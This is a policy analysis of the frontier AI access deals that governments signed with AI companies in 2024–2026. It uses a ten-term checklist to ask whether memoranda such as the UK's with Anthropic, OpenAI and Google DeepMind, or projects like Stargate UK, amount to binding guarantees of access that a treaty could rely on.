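# Government access deals for frontier AI, 2024–2026, and what they show about treaty guarantees

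## What a guarantee of AI access would have to contain

An access deal is an arrangement, binding or not, that lets a government or its population use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have signed many such deals with ministries, federal agencies and school systems.

Researchers who design international agreements on AI have proposed a related exchange between states. A forgoing state would promise by treaty not to develop frontier AI and would receive the technology's benefits in return. No state has yet made or received such a promise. The existing deals come closest, but comparing them with a promise of access requires first knowing what that promise would have to contain.

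Access to "frontier" AI is hard to guarantee partly because the frontier moves. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes frontier models as the largest yet by the computation used to train them, and says they may pose significant risks to national security. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. A model at the frontier when a state signs will have fallen behind a few years later. "Frontier access" can therefore mean access to the best model on the day of signature or to the best model on every day after it, and the second is a far larger promise.

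### Four forms of access

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes access through finished applications, programming interfaces and published copies of the model. Some government deals add a fourth form, servers inside the recipient state. The forms differ most in who can end the service.

With a user subscription, people log in to an application such as ChatGPT, and the model runs on the supplier's servers. The supplier can cut off one account or a whole country. Dennis and colleagues record that in January 2025 OpenAI did not serve seven UN member states, including China, Iran and Russia.

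Metered use works through an application programming interface (API). A ministry's own software sends text to the supplier's servers and gets text back, and the ministry pays by the token, a fragment of a word. The supplier can cancel the ministry's credentials at any moment. This is likely to do more damage than cancelling a subscription, because a tax office or a hospital may have built its own services on the API. Subscriptions and metered use are both hosted access, meaning the model never leaves the supplier's machines. The supplier's home state, whose law governs the company, may also be able to order it to cut off access. Hosted access can end abruptly, as the suspension of Anthropic's models in 2026 showed.

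For secure access to AI, who administers the servers matters more than where they are. A recipient state that hosts the servers controls the land and the electricity, so it can shut the site down, but it cannot necessarily keep it running. If the supplier's engineers administer the machines and hold the keys to the model, they can leave the chips idle, and the supplier's home state can refuse licences for replacements.

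The last form is a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them and has enough computing power can run the model, and the supplier cannot shut it off unless it has built in a technical lock. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a very restrictive treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they consider it infeasible to stop people using weights that developers have already released, and aim only to prevent large modifications. The supplier can still withhold the next version, however, leaving the holder with an outdated model, and the chips needed to run it wear out.

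### The bargain in the treaty proposals

Dennis and colleagues argue that a state might give up its own AI programme in return for a promise of shared benefits. States race to build AI partly because losing the race looks harmful. If the leading states commit to sharing income and useful technology with the others, losing becomes less harmful, and a state that is behind may do better by cutting its own investment and taking the shared benefits than by entering a risky contest. For this to work, the commitments have to be credible.

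A small calculation shows how much hangs on that condition. Let B be the value of the promised benefits, L the loss to a state that has given up its programme and then finds the supply cut off, R what it could expect from developing AI itself, and q the probability that the supplier keeps its word. Forgoing pays if

qB − (1 − q)L > R.

With invented values of 100 for B, 50 for L and 40 for R, the state should accept only if q is above 0.6. A supplier can make the bargain more attractive by promising more, raising q or lowering L. A guarantee is meant to do the last two. Dennis and colleagues describe the danger behind L, which is that a leading state could renege and leave a recipient that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than before. They conclude that such schemes will likely need mechanisms for commitment and accountability.

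They also report an objection to the bargain itself. In some models of competition between states, sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which can lead a follower to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. The strength of this objection depends on the form of access. A subscription for schoolteachers narrows the gap very little. A copy of the weights may narrow it a good deal, so the supplier's home state has most reason to refuse the form of access that best protects the recipient.

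The proposals mostly define the benefits loosely. Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as any effort that helps other countries gain from AI, economically or socially, or gain from it sooner. This includes sharing computing power and data, providing access to AI systems, and transferring money. The definition is sensible for a survey of options, but it would be weak as a treaty term because a state could make every effort in good faith and the recipient could still receive almost nothing.

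An early proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), sketches a new institution, a Frontier AI Collaborative, that would use pooled money from member states and development programmes to acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them. The Collaborative could serve as a channel for legitimate international access, and the paper suggests "more speculatively" that this might also calm competition between states. In "Chips for Peace", a framework published by the legal research organisation LawAI, participating states would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems broadly, especially with states that would not benefit by default, but the commitment to share "broadly" does not specify an amount.

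Belfield's proposal is more concrete, but it concerns chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have a mandate to promote access and benefit-sharing alongside its safeguards, and only states that complied with the safeguards could import the most advanced chips. A state can tell fairly exactly what it would lose by staying outside, but it is harder to tell what it would receive by joining, beyond permission to buy the chips.

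Scher and colleagues propose a different bargain, in which the leaders stop too. Their draft prohibits every party from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Because the frontier would stop advancing, the benefits to preserve would be the use of existing models and of safe, specialised applications. They mention "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" as an inducement to join. Yet any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, and a technical body would have to approve each transfer of AI chips. The United States and China could each veto that body's decisions, so a state with its own copy of a model's weights could still depend on both of them for the hardware to run the model at scale.

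*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and lists benefit sharing among the incentives that might bring in states far from the frontier. The treaty it recommends has provisions on computing thresholds, audits of models and developers, reporting by cloud companies and verification, but none on benefit sharing.

### Guarantees and their near relations

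From here on, "access guarantee" means a binding promise to keep supplying defined AI services for a stated period, with a remedy if supply stops. Four other things resemble it.

An offer is a supplier's statement that it is willing to supply. Suppose a company announces that any government may buy its service on published terms during the next twelve months, and a ministry plans its budget around the announcement. Some legal systems would require the company to keep the offer open for all twelve months, but the company would still owe the ministry no service until the ministry accepted.

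A discount changes only the price. A binding one-year contract that charges an agency one dollar in total is a harder case, because it is enforceable, defines the service and sets an end date, and so comes close to a guarantee. Whether it is one depends on the remedy if the supplier stops early. If the supplier may do so and owes only a refund, stopping costs it at most a dollar. A refund therefore protects the buyer less as the discount gets deeper.

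With an export licence, the home state permits a company to sell but does not require it to. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a related draft treaty, describes a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips within party states. The treaty would bind the governments that joined it, and the presumption would be useful, but a chip maker with a full order book could still decline an order without any government breaching the treaty.

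A statement of intent records what the parties hope to do. Most memoranda of understanding are statements of intent, but a binding document can also contain one. For example, the preamble to Scher and colleagues' draft describes the parties as "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". Lawyers may use a preamble to interpret the articles that follow it, but the phrase alone doesn't oblige any party to supply anything.

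Ordinary software contracts would often fail this strict standard, since suppliers commonly keep a right to suspend service. That may be tolerable for an ordinary customer, because a ministry that loses one chatbot can usually buy another. But a forgoing state would have given up its own alternative by treaty, and might have only one or two suppliers left to turn to.

### The ten-term checklist

Ten questions break the definition into parts that a reader can look for in any deal.

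1. The guarantor is the company, state or institution that is answerable if the promised access fails.
2. The beneficiary is the body or group of people with a right to use the service.
3. The service is the model or class of models on offer, the form of access, and any right to newer versions.
4. The quantity is the amount of use, in accounts, tokens or computing capacity.
5. The price is what the recipient pays, in money or in kind, and how long that price holds.
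6. The duration runs from the start of supply to the earliest date on which the supplier may end it.
7. The conditions are what the recipient must do, or refrain from doing, to keep its access.
8. The suspension term settles who may interrupt the service, on what grounds and after how much notice.
9. The remedy is what the recipient gets if supply stops in breach of the promise.
10. Publication is the question whether outsiders can read the terms.

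Some of these, including price, are less simple than they look. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that a million input tokens and a million output tokens with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $18, or roughly 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A subsidy would help in both countries. But Dennis and colleagues also found that prices per token were falling fast, so a state that fixed its price for ten years might end up paying more than everyone else.

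Conditions can defeat the purpose of an access deal. Dennis and colleagues give the examples of a ban on developing competing models and a duty to use only the supplier's cloud. A treaty with forgoing states would be meant to limit development, but it is also supposed to compensate them. A commercial deal with the same limit would leave a state dependent on its supplier without that compensation.

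How long a guarantee lasts depends on its exit clause as much as on its stated term. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving such an agreement. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so this notice should let the signatories stay ahead of an outsider that has begun to build. The period is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. If the access promise lapses when the supplier's home state withdraws, then even under a twenty-year guarantee a forgoing state would have only four months to find another supplier, or to build a capacity it had promised not to have, with chips it might not own.

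Each answer gets one of three verdicts. A term is offered if a party has publicly committed to something specific enough for an outsider to check. It is withheld if the deal excludes it or leaves it to the supplier's discretion, for example by letting the supplier suspend service at any time for any reason. It is vague if the wording is too loose to check or the public record does not mention it. A term missing from the public record may still be in the contract, so a verdict of vague describes only the public record.

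The deals fall into five families. The table gives one early example of each.

| Family | Early example |
|---|---|
| UK memoranda | February 2025: the UK government and Anthropic sign a memorandum of understanding |
| OpenAI for Countries | May 2025: OpenAI opens a partnership programme for national governments |
| The UAE campus | May 2025: OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and partners announce the Stargate data centres in Abu Dhabi |
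| US federal deals | August 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic each offer their models to federal agencies for one dollar |
| National education rollouts | February 2025: Estonia and OpenAI announce ChatGPT for secondary schools |

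## Which agreements are public and which are not

Publication is the last of the ten questions on the checklist, but how much of a deal is public determines how well outsiders can answer the other nine. Some deals are available in full on a government website, while for others the public has only a summary, a company's blog post, or a number that a reporter got from an unnamed source.

### Four degrees of disclosure

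When an agreement's full text is public, an outsider can check it for all ten terms and see which are missing. If it has no remedy clause, it gives no remedy. Britain publishes its memoranda with AI companies in full, including the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). But other agreements can accompany a published one. In *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, announced a separate research memorandum with the company. It covers shared data and joint publications, and someone who read only the main memorandum would miss it.

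An official summary usually names the parties and the headline quantity and outlines the conditions, but it seldom covers price, duration, suspension or remedy. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes a one-gigawatt data centre, part of a planned five-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, that is to meet "robust US security standards". The gigawatt figure measures electricity and does not specify who may use the computers. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) noted that the Gulf announcements that week also left it unclear who could use the chips and for what.

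Company announcements tend to give more detail about the service and its users. OpenAI's (2025) announcement of its partnership with Greece named the product (ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities), the first users (teachers in selected upper-secondary schools) and the start (that academic year), but gave no price, end date or remedy. The wording can also be vague on the most important points. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", which could mean a paid subscription for every resident or little more than ordinary availability.

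When an agreement is known only from press reports, all ten terms remain vague. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cited unnamed sources who said the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The figure may well be right, but outsiders have no document to check it against.

The table gives the main public document for each deal. The US–UAE arrangement appears twice because two governments have described the framework, but only the press has given a figure for the number of chips.

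| Deal | Degree of disclosure | Date | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic memorandum | Full text | February 2025 | UK government |
| UK–OpenAI memorandum | Full text | 21 July 2025 | UK government |
| UK–Google DeepMind memorandum | Full text | 11 December 2025 | UK government |
| US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership | Official summary | 16 May 2025 | UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| One-dollar offers to US federal agencies | Official summary | August 2025 | US General Services Administration |
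| ChatGPT in Estonian secondary schools | Company announcement | February 2025 | OpenAI |
| Stargate UAE | Company announcement | May 2025 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI for Greece | Company announcement | 5 September 2025 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI for Chile | Company announcement | Undated | OpenAI |
| Yearly import of Nvidia chips by the UAE | Press reports only | May 2025 | Reuters |

The three deals published in full are all memoranda without legal force. The contracts that would bind a supplier, such as those behind the Abu Dhabi data centres, have not been published in full. A survey of published texts would therefore probably understate what access deals commit suppliers to.

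### A printed memorandum and a company's post

Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind and Chile's with OpenAI both set out areas where the government and the company plan to work together, and neither commits the government to buy anything. But much more information is public about the British one.

Demis Hassabis signed the memorandum as chief executive of Google DeepMind, but the UK government's text names Google LLC of Mountain View, California, as the company's party to it, so an outsider would look to Google LLC as guarantor. The same passage makes the memorandum voluntary and not legally binding, so a court could not enforce it against Google LLC. It runs for 36 months from the last signature. Any purchase would go through a separate procurement, and the UK government (2025) confirmed in its press release that the memorandum contains no financial commitments.

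The public source for the Chilean memorandum is a post by OpenAI. The company states there that the memorandum sets no investment or purchasing commitment, and that the parties will agree separately on activities, eligibility, resources and access to technology. Outsiders can conclude that Chile does not yet have a promised quantity of anything. But OpenAI does not give the memorandum's length, the legal entity that signed it, or the way either side may end it, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, OpenAI could withdraw on thirty days' notice.

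Company posts about these agreements can be accurate. OpenAI said its memorandum with the British government contained "non-binding commitments to explore" various projects, and the text matches that description. Readers can check this only because the government published the memorandum.

### Treaty registration

Article 102 of the UN Charter (United Nations, 1945) requires members to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. The UN General Assembly's regulations apply this duty to any such agreement once it is in force, "whatever its form and descriptive name", so calling a binding agreement a memorandum would not avoid registration. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretariat* explains that registering a non-binding memorandum would not make it a treaty.

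The penalty for keeping an agreement secret is mild. Under the UN Charter, an unregistered treaty still binds its parties, but they may not invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the Court treated the signed minutes of a meeting as an international agreement and held that a failure to register it would not affect its validity. The League of Nations had a harsher rule, under which a treaty did not bind until its parties registered it.

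Article 102 would cover a binding guarantee of AI access between two states, but not a contract between a state and a foreign company. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company* case (1952), Britain argued that Iran's 1933 oil concession to the company was also in effect a treaty between the two governments, but the Court found that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation. The same reasoning would keep a ministry's contract with OpenAI or Anthropic out of the UN's register, however important it was.

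### The Case-Zablocki Act

American law goes further by covering some non-binding documents. Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 to learn about international agreements that presidents were making without the Senate. A 2022 amendment extended the act to "qualifying non-binding instruments", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The State Department must now report these to Congress every month and publish most of them at least every 120 days.

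*Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (Bradley, 2024) reproduces the definition. The US government's counterpart must be a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity, "including non-state actors". In addition, either the instrument could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or a senior member of either congressional foreign affairs committee has asked about it in writing. Side letters count as part of the text.

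The Act can cover a non-binding deal between the US government and a foreign company, because a foreign company is a non-state actor. In most access deals, however, a foreign government signs with an American company. The Chilean memorandum is one of these, so it falls outside the Act even though a US Commerce Department export programme supports the partnership. The one-dollar offers also fall outside the Act because both sides are American.

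Binding contracts can also fall outside the disclosure rules. The State Department's rule in the Federal Register (2023) limits international agreements to those between states, state agencies and intergovernmental organisations, and excludes arrangements governed solely by national law. An enforceable contract under US law between a US agency and a foreign AI company would therefore be neither an international agreement nor a non-binding instrument.

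The US–UAE partnership is a better fit. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as a framework between governments, and it plausibly has a significant effect on foreign policy. Informality does not rule out reporting, since the twelve instruments that the State Department (2026) reported to Congress on 30 January 2026 include a joint fact sheet with Australia. None of the twelve concerns the UAE or access to AI, but the list covers only one reporting round, eight months after the partnership began, so the department may have reported the framework at another time.

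The government can lawfully keep such a framework off the public website. The publication duty exempts classified information and anything else US law protects from disclosure. The definition also excludes instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service doubts whether the Act requires anyone to write down an oral non-binding deal, which could matter if an official gave a verbal assurance about chips.

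Compliance is also uneven. *International Commitments* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covers the 311 agreements and instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late and missed the publication deadline for about half of a sample. Agencies make the first judgment on whether a non-binding instrument is important enough to report, so auditors who start from the reported instruments will not easily find those an agency wrongly left out. Under the 2023 rule, failing to comply does not affect an instrument's validity or give anyone a right to sue.

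Congress can press for the text of an agreement. In April 2025 the senior opposition member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked in writing for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the department supplied the diplomatic notes in its May report. A legislator could request the US–UAE framework in the same way. This method depends on a legislator's interest, and it produces the text after the governments have made their promises. The Cato Institute (2026) makes the related point that transparency is not the same as consent.

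### Procurement notices and freedom of information

Two branches of domestic law come closer to covering commercial access deals than either of these rules, because they apply to the public body regardless of the supplier's nationality.

Procurement law requires public buyers to announce many of their purchases. Under EU rules, a public body must publish a notice after it awards a contract above certain values. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 also requires buyers to publish the text of most contracts worth more than £5 million, with sensitive commercial details removed. An award notice usually gives the supplier and the price, and often the dates. It is much less likely to include the suspension clause or the remedy, so an outsider needs the contract itself to see those terms.

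These rules apply to purchases, so they do not cover memoranda under which a government buys nothing. They may not cover free pilots either, and a one-dollar contract would fall below any ordinary value threshold. A supplier that gives its service away can therefore become part of a government's daily work with less of a public record than one that charges full price.

Freedom of information laws let people request government documents, which can include memoranda as well as contracts. Under Chile's 2008 transparency law, anyone can ask a ministry for its documents, so a Chilean journalist could request the memorandum behind OpenAI's post, though the ministry might refuse to release part of it. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests, unless the public interest favours release, and the US act protects confidential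 commercial information that companies give to agencies. These laws apply to public bodies, so a requester generally has no claim against the company itself.

### The argument over confidential terms

Suppliers and governments have good reasons for keeping some terms secret. The best is that secrecy can let a company charge poorer countries less. Suppose a company charges a rich ministry $20 a month per user and would accept $4 from a poor one. If the lower price became public, the rich ministry would ask for it too, and the company might prefer to lose the poor customer. Secrecy could therefore help the countries where, according to Dennis and colleagues' figures, AI services cost the most relative to income.

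Security is another reason for secrecy, because an agreement on a data centre may describe how the operator guards the model weights, and publishing that would help a thief. Secrecy also protects a government's negotiating position. A ministry that has accepted a weak suspension clause from one company would not want the next company to know.

Those arguments work for a ministry buying software, but under a treaty other states also need to see the terms. If a state gives up developing frontier AI in return for a secret promise of access, the other parties can't judge whether it has good reason to keep its side of the bargain, and might reasonably suspect that it is keeping a programme of its own in reserve. A supplier could also tell each state that considers joining later that it was being offered the best terms available, and none could check. Secrecy may also hurt the recipient, because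 it could not invoke an unregistered treaty before the International Court of Justice.

A supplier has good grounds to withhold the details of site security and fair grounds to withhold unit prices, but much weaker grounds to withhold the guarantor, the duration, the conditions, the suspension term or the remedy. Another treaty party needs details such as the notice period to judge whether the promise will hold, and a thief would gain almost nothing from them.

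Withholding prices is harder to justify, since later signatories would want to compare them. One option is to file the full text with a treaty body and publish a version without prices. Congress similarly receives classified agreements under the Case-Zablocki Act that are left off the public website. This arrangement would reassure existing parties, but a state still deciding whether to join would see only the public version unless the treaty also let candidates read the prices in confidence.

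## The UK memoranda: promises without legal force

Britain publishes its memoranda with AI companies in full, so readers can see what each company has undertaken to do. Between February and December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda with four developers of large AI models: Anthropic, the Canadian company Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), also lists one with Nvidia, which mainly sells chips.

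None of the four memoranda is legally binding, but a company that breaks its promises can still face consequences. A minister can complain in public, and the next government the company approaches may take its word less seriously. This pressure depends on outsiders being able to tell that a promise has been broken, so it helps to ask what would count as a breach of each sentence.

### "Will", "may" and "explore"

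In non-binding documents between governments, British officials usually write "will" where a treaty would use "shall". "Will" is therefore about as firm as a memorandum gets, and if a company says it will do something specific, others can see if it fails to. "May" leaves the company free to do nothing. "Explore" is nearly as weak, since a company can discuss an idea briefly, drop it, and still have explored it. "Will explore" sounds firmer than "explore" but is no harder to satisfy.

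In the three sections of the UK government's memorandum with OpenAI on what the parties plan to do together, "will" appears three times and "may" five times. OpenAI will help to "identify opportunities" for using AI, to "identify potential routes" to new infrastructure, and to "improve understanding" of what models can do and what risks they carry. The more definite projects all come after "may", so OpenAI could do none of them and still comply with the text. They include work on justice, defence and education, a programme for sharing technical information, and a role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones, the areas where the government wants companies to build data centres.

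Anthropic's memorandum is the earliest of the four. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties "are collaborating to explore" how AI could help people find government information and services online. They also "intend to deepen" the partnership "by exploring" other subjects, such as support for start-ups and universities. The firmest promise is that DSIT and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" through the AI Security Institute. Anthropic would break that promise by ending the collaboration, but one small project a year would probably satisfy it.

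Cohere made a more definite promise. Most of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is as loose as the others, but it commits Cohere to supporting two planned government fellowships. One teaches AI skills to researchers in other fields, and the other brings AI researchers from overseas to Britain. Cohere "will provide fellows with access to their latest state-of-the-art models", along with expert support. A fellow who did not get access could cite that line. The promise is still small, because the government decides how many fellows there are, and the text does not specify how much they may use the models or whether they keep access after the fellowship ends.

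The word "will" appears thirteen times in the three main sections of the UK government's memorandum with Google DeepMind, and "may" appears only once. Several of the thirteen introduce only weak commitments. Google "will explore" an offer called Gemini for Government, and "will seek to develop" a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. But two passages, on access for scientists and for the AI Security Institute, are firmer than anything in OpenAI's memorandum.

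| Company | Firmest wording on access or collaboration | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research with the AI Security Institute "will continue" | Ending the research |
| Cohere | "Will provide fellows with access" to its latest models | Refusing a fellow |
| OpenAI | "Will collaborate to improve understanding" of capabilities and risks | Refusing to work with officials at all |
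| Google DeepMind | UK scientists "will receive priority access" to its latest science tools | Serving other countries' scientists first |

### Priority access for 36 months

Google named scientific tools including AI co-scientist (which proposes hypotheses), AlphaEvolve (which searches for better algorithms), AlphaGenome (which predicts the effects of changes in DNA) and WeatherNext (which forecasts weather). The promise covers Google's "latest" science models, so, read literally, it extends to newer science models as they appear.

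It is less clear who benefits. "The UK's scientific research community" certainly includes a university biologist, but it might not include a drug company's laboratory. "Priority" also covers only the order of access, not the amount. Google could keep its word by giving British scientists a tool one day before everyone else, and priority would not help them if Google decided to give the tool to nobody.

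The memorandum should run for 36 months, until about December 2028, but it does not guarantee access to Google's science tools for that long. Google takes part voluntarily, so it could withdraw the tools in the second month without breaking the law or having to give notice. The price is also unsettled, because Google has not agreed to supply the tools free.

### Testing a model and using it

Google also promised the AI Security Institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". This is access for testing, in which a small group of specialists receives a model, often before its release, and looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It does not let a hospital or tax office run anything on the model. Access for use, which Cohere promised its fellows and Google promised scientists, lets people do their own work with a model. No company promises the civil service or the public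 the use of a frontier model in any of the four memoranda.

Suppliers have more reason to grant access for testing than for wide use. Testing takes little computing power, and the institute may find a flaw before customers do. Wide use takes a great deal of computing power, which the supplier could otherwise sell. A company that readily gives testers access could therefore still be a poor guarantor of the wider access a forgoing state would need.

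Later events are consistent with Google's promise to the testers. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced days or weeks earlier. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* attributes the institute's access to voluntary agreements with the main developers. Google might have granted access without the memorandum, since companies were already working with the institute before 2025.

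Narayan was speaking a month after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. He was confident that testing would go on, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Anthropic's memorandum gives Britain little protection against losing access, because it does not specify which models the institute may test. The institute wrote in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic could withhold that model and still "continue" the research collaboration, as the memorandum puts it.

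### No trials in seven months

The best evidence on whether the memoranda have been carried out concerns OpenAI's. Valliance, a consultancy, made a Freedom of Information request asking what the memorandum had led to. DSIT replied that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI". UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported the reply in March, more than seven months after the signing. Valliance sells advice on adopting AI and may benefit if the government looks slow, but the quoted statement came from DSIT.

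The reply is narrower than the headlines about it suggest. It covers only trials that DSIT itself ran under one of the four memoranda, so it would not include a ministry that bought ChatGPT through an ordinary contract. Even so, public-sector adoption was the first practical subject in that memorandum, and seven months is long enough to set up a small trial.

In the same month an MP asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan described the memoranda as a way to support cooperation with industry and referred the MP to the published texts (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The three texts contain no number of users or projects, and the only deadline in them is the end of Google's 36 months.

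OpenAI's account was more positive. In an April statement carried by The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026), it said it was delivering on its commitments under the memorandum "to adopt frontier AI in UK public services". That is a firmer commitment than the one in the memorandum, in which OpenAI and DSIT agreed to identify opportunities for adoption. The company and the department can both be right, since OpenAI could have identified opportunities without DSIT trying any of them.

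### Stargate UK

OpenAI's largest British project came two months after its memorandum. *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), published in September during preparations for a state visit by Donald Trump, announced a partnership between OpenAI, Nvidia and the data-centre company Nscale to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain. The project was intended for customers for whom the location matters, such as critical public services, banks and national security bodies. It would have hosted the models inside the recipient state, which none of the four memoranda promises.

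OpenAI said it would "explore offtake up to 8,000 GPUs" in the first quarter of 2026, "with the potential to scale to 31,000 GPUs over time". GPUs are the processors that run AI models, and "offtake" here means renting capacity that another company, Nscale, would install. OpenAI was therefore considering at most 8,000 GPUs at first and named no minimum, though press reports often gave the size of the project as 8,000 processors, rising to 31,000. In its next sentence, OpenAI wrote that this capacity "will enable" its models to run locally, which made the benefit sound certain even though the company had only said it would explore renting it.

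In April 2026 OpenAI put the project on hold. It said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. The National noted that energy prices had risen with the war in Iran, and Computer Weekly reported that the regulatory concern was mainly copyright. The trade publication Verdict reported that OpenAI had not gone ahead with renting the 8,000 chips. DSIT replied that it was still working with OpenAI and other companies to increase the country's computing capacity.

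The Guardian then used information requests to find out how far the project had got. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. Ko (2026), in a Korean-language report for the news agency Newspim, identifies the site as Cobalt Park in North Tyneside, the only one OpenAI had named. According to the report, the records showed no formal meeting between the local council and either OpenAI or Nscale, and the only recorded visit was by Nvidia, in February 2026. Nscale said that its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside, but did not say whether he had met the council.

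Missing records are imperfect evidence, because a company that plans to rent processors from a data-centre operator may let the operator handle the site, and informal contacts may not be recorded. An unnamed person close to the project told the Guardian that the government had wanted a big announcement and had asked OpenAI and Nscale to take part. That would explain a lot, but the claim comes from one anonymous source.

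The findings on electricity are harder to dismiss. According to documents from Britain's energy system operator, the planned site had no grid connection, although there was a proposal for it to generate its own power. Computer Weekly put Cobalt Park's existing data-centre capacity at about 35 megawatts. If each processor and its share of the cooling draw roughly two kilowatts, 8,000 processors would need about 16 megawatts and 31,000 would need about 62. The first stage might have fitted into the existing buildings if they had room, but the full project would have needed new capacity there or elsewhere.

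The investment figures were also less certain than they appeared. The government had said that the growth zone around the site would attract £30 billion, but only £10 billion of that was firm, and it came from the investment company Blackstone for a separate data centre. When asked about the other £20 billion, the government said this was roughly the cost of filling the site with data centres using 1.1 gigawatts, which means it had counted an estimate of building costs as money that investors would bring.

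When the Guardian put its findings to OpenAI in July, the company repeated its April position and gave no date for a restart. The government maintained that the growth zone was on course, with more than 400 megawatts due from 2028. That would not by itself revive Stargate UK, because other companies can build in the zone. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the US–UK technology deal announced alongside the project was only partly back under negotiation in late October. In the same month, Microsoft dropped its plan to become a tenant at a different Nscale data centre because of concerns about the power supply (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). Those concerns make it more believable that electricity was a real obstacle for OpenAI too.

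OpenAI broke no promise by pausing. It had said in the memorandum only that the collaboration might include exploring a role in the growth zones, and in the announcement only that it would explore renting processors. It explored both. A hospital that had planned a service around those processors would have had no claim against OpenAI or Nscale under either document.

### The case for memoranda

The usual arguments for signing a memorandum instead of a contract are speed and flexibility. A memorandum needs no tender or vote in Parliament, and the parties can change course when the technology changes. DSIT signed four in ten months, but trials did not quickly follow the one with OpenAI. The record can't show whether a binding contract would have led to trials sooner, since a tender might have taken most of those seven months.

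Flexibility is useful when a model can be out of date within a year. Cohere and Google dealt with this by promising their "latest" models, which shows that a promise can be fairly definite without naming a particular model that will age. Flexibility also spares the government from paying for a service it no longer wants, and it let OpenAI stop Stargate UK without owing anyone compensation.

I find fair procurement the more persuasive argument.

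Public bodies must normally let suppliers compete for their contracts, so DSIT could not properly promise OpenAI or Google a future purchase. Under Google's memorandum, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition. Some MPs still worry about the effect on British firms, because a company that works closely with officials learns what they need before a tender opens. In an answer about competition reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan said the government was committed to making its partnerships benefit the British AI industry.

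Procurement law explains why the government doesn't promise to buy anything, but it doesn't explain why the companies promise to supply so little. Under English law, a company can sign a deed that binds it even if it receives no payment. Google could have signed one guaranteeing the AI Security Institute a month with each new model before release, or guaranteeing scientists six months' notice before it withdrew a tool. Neither promise would have required the government to buy anything, although Google might well have refused to make either.

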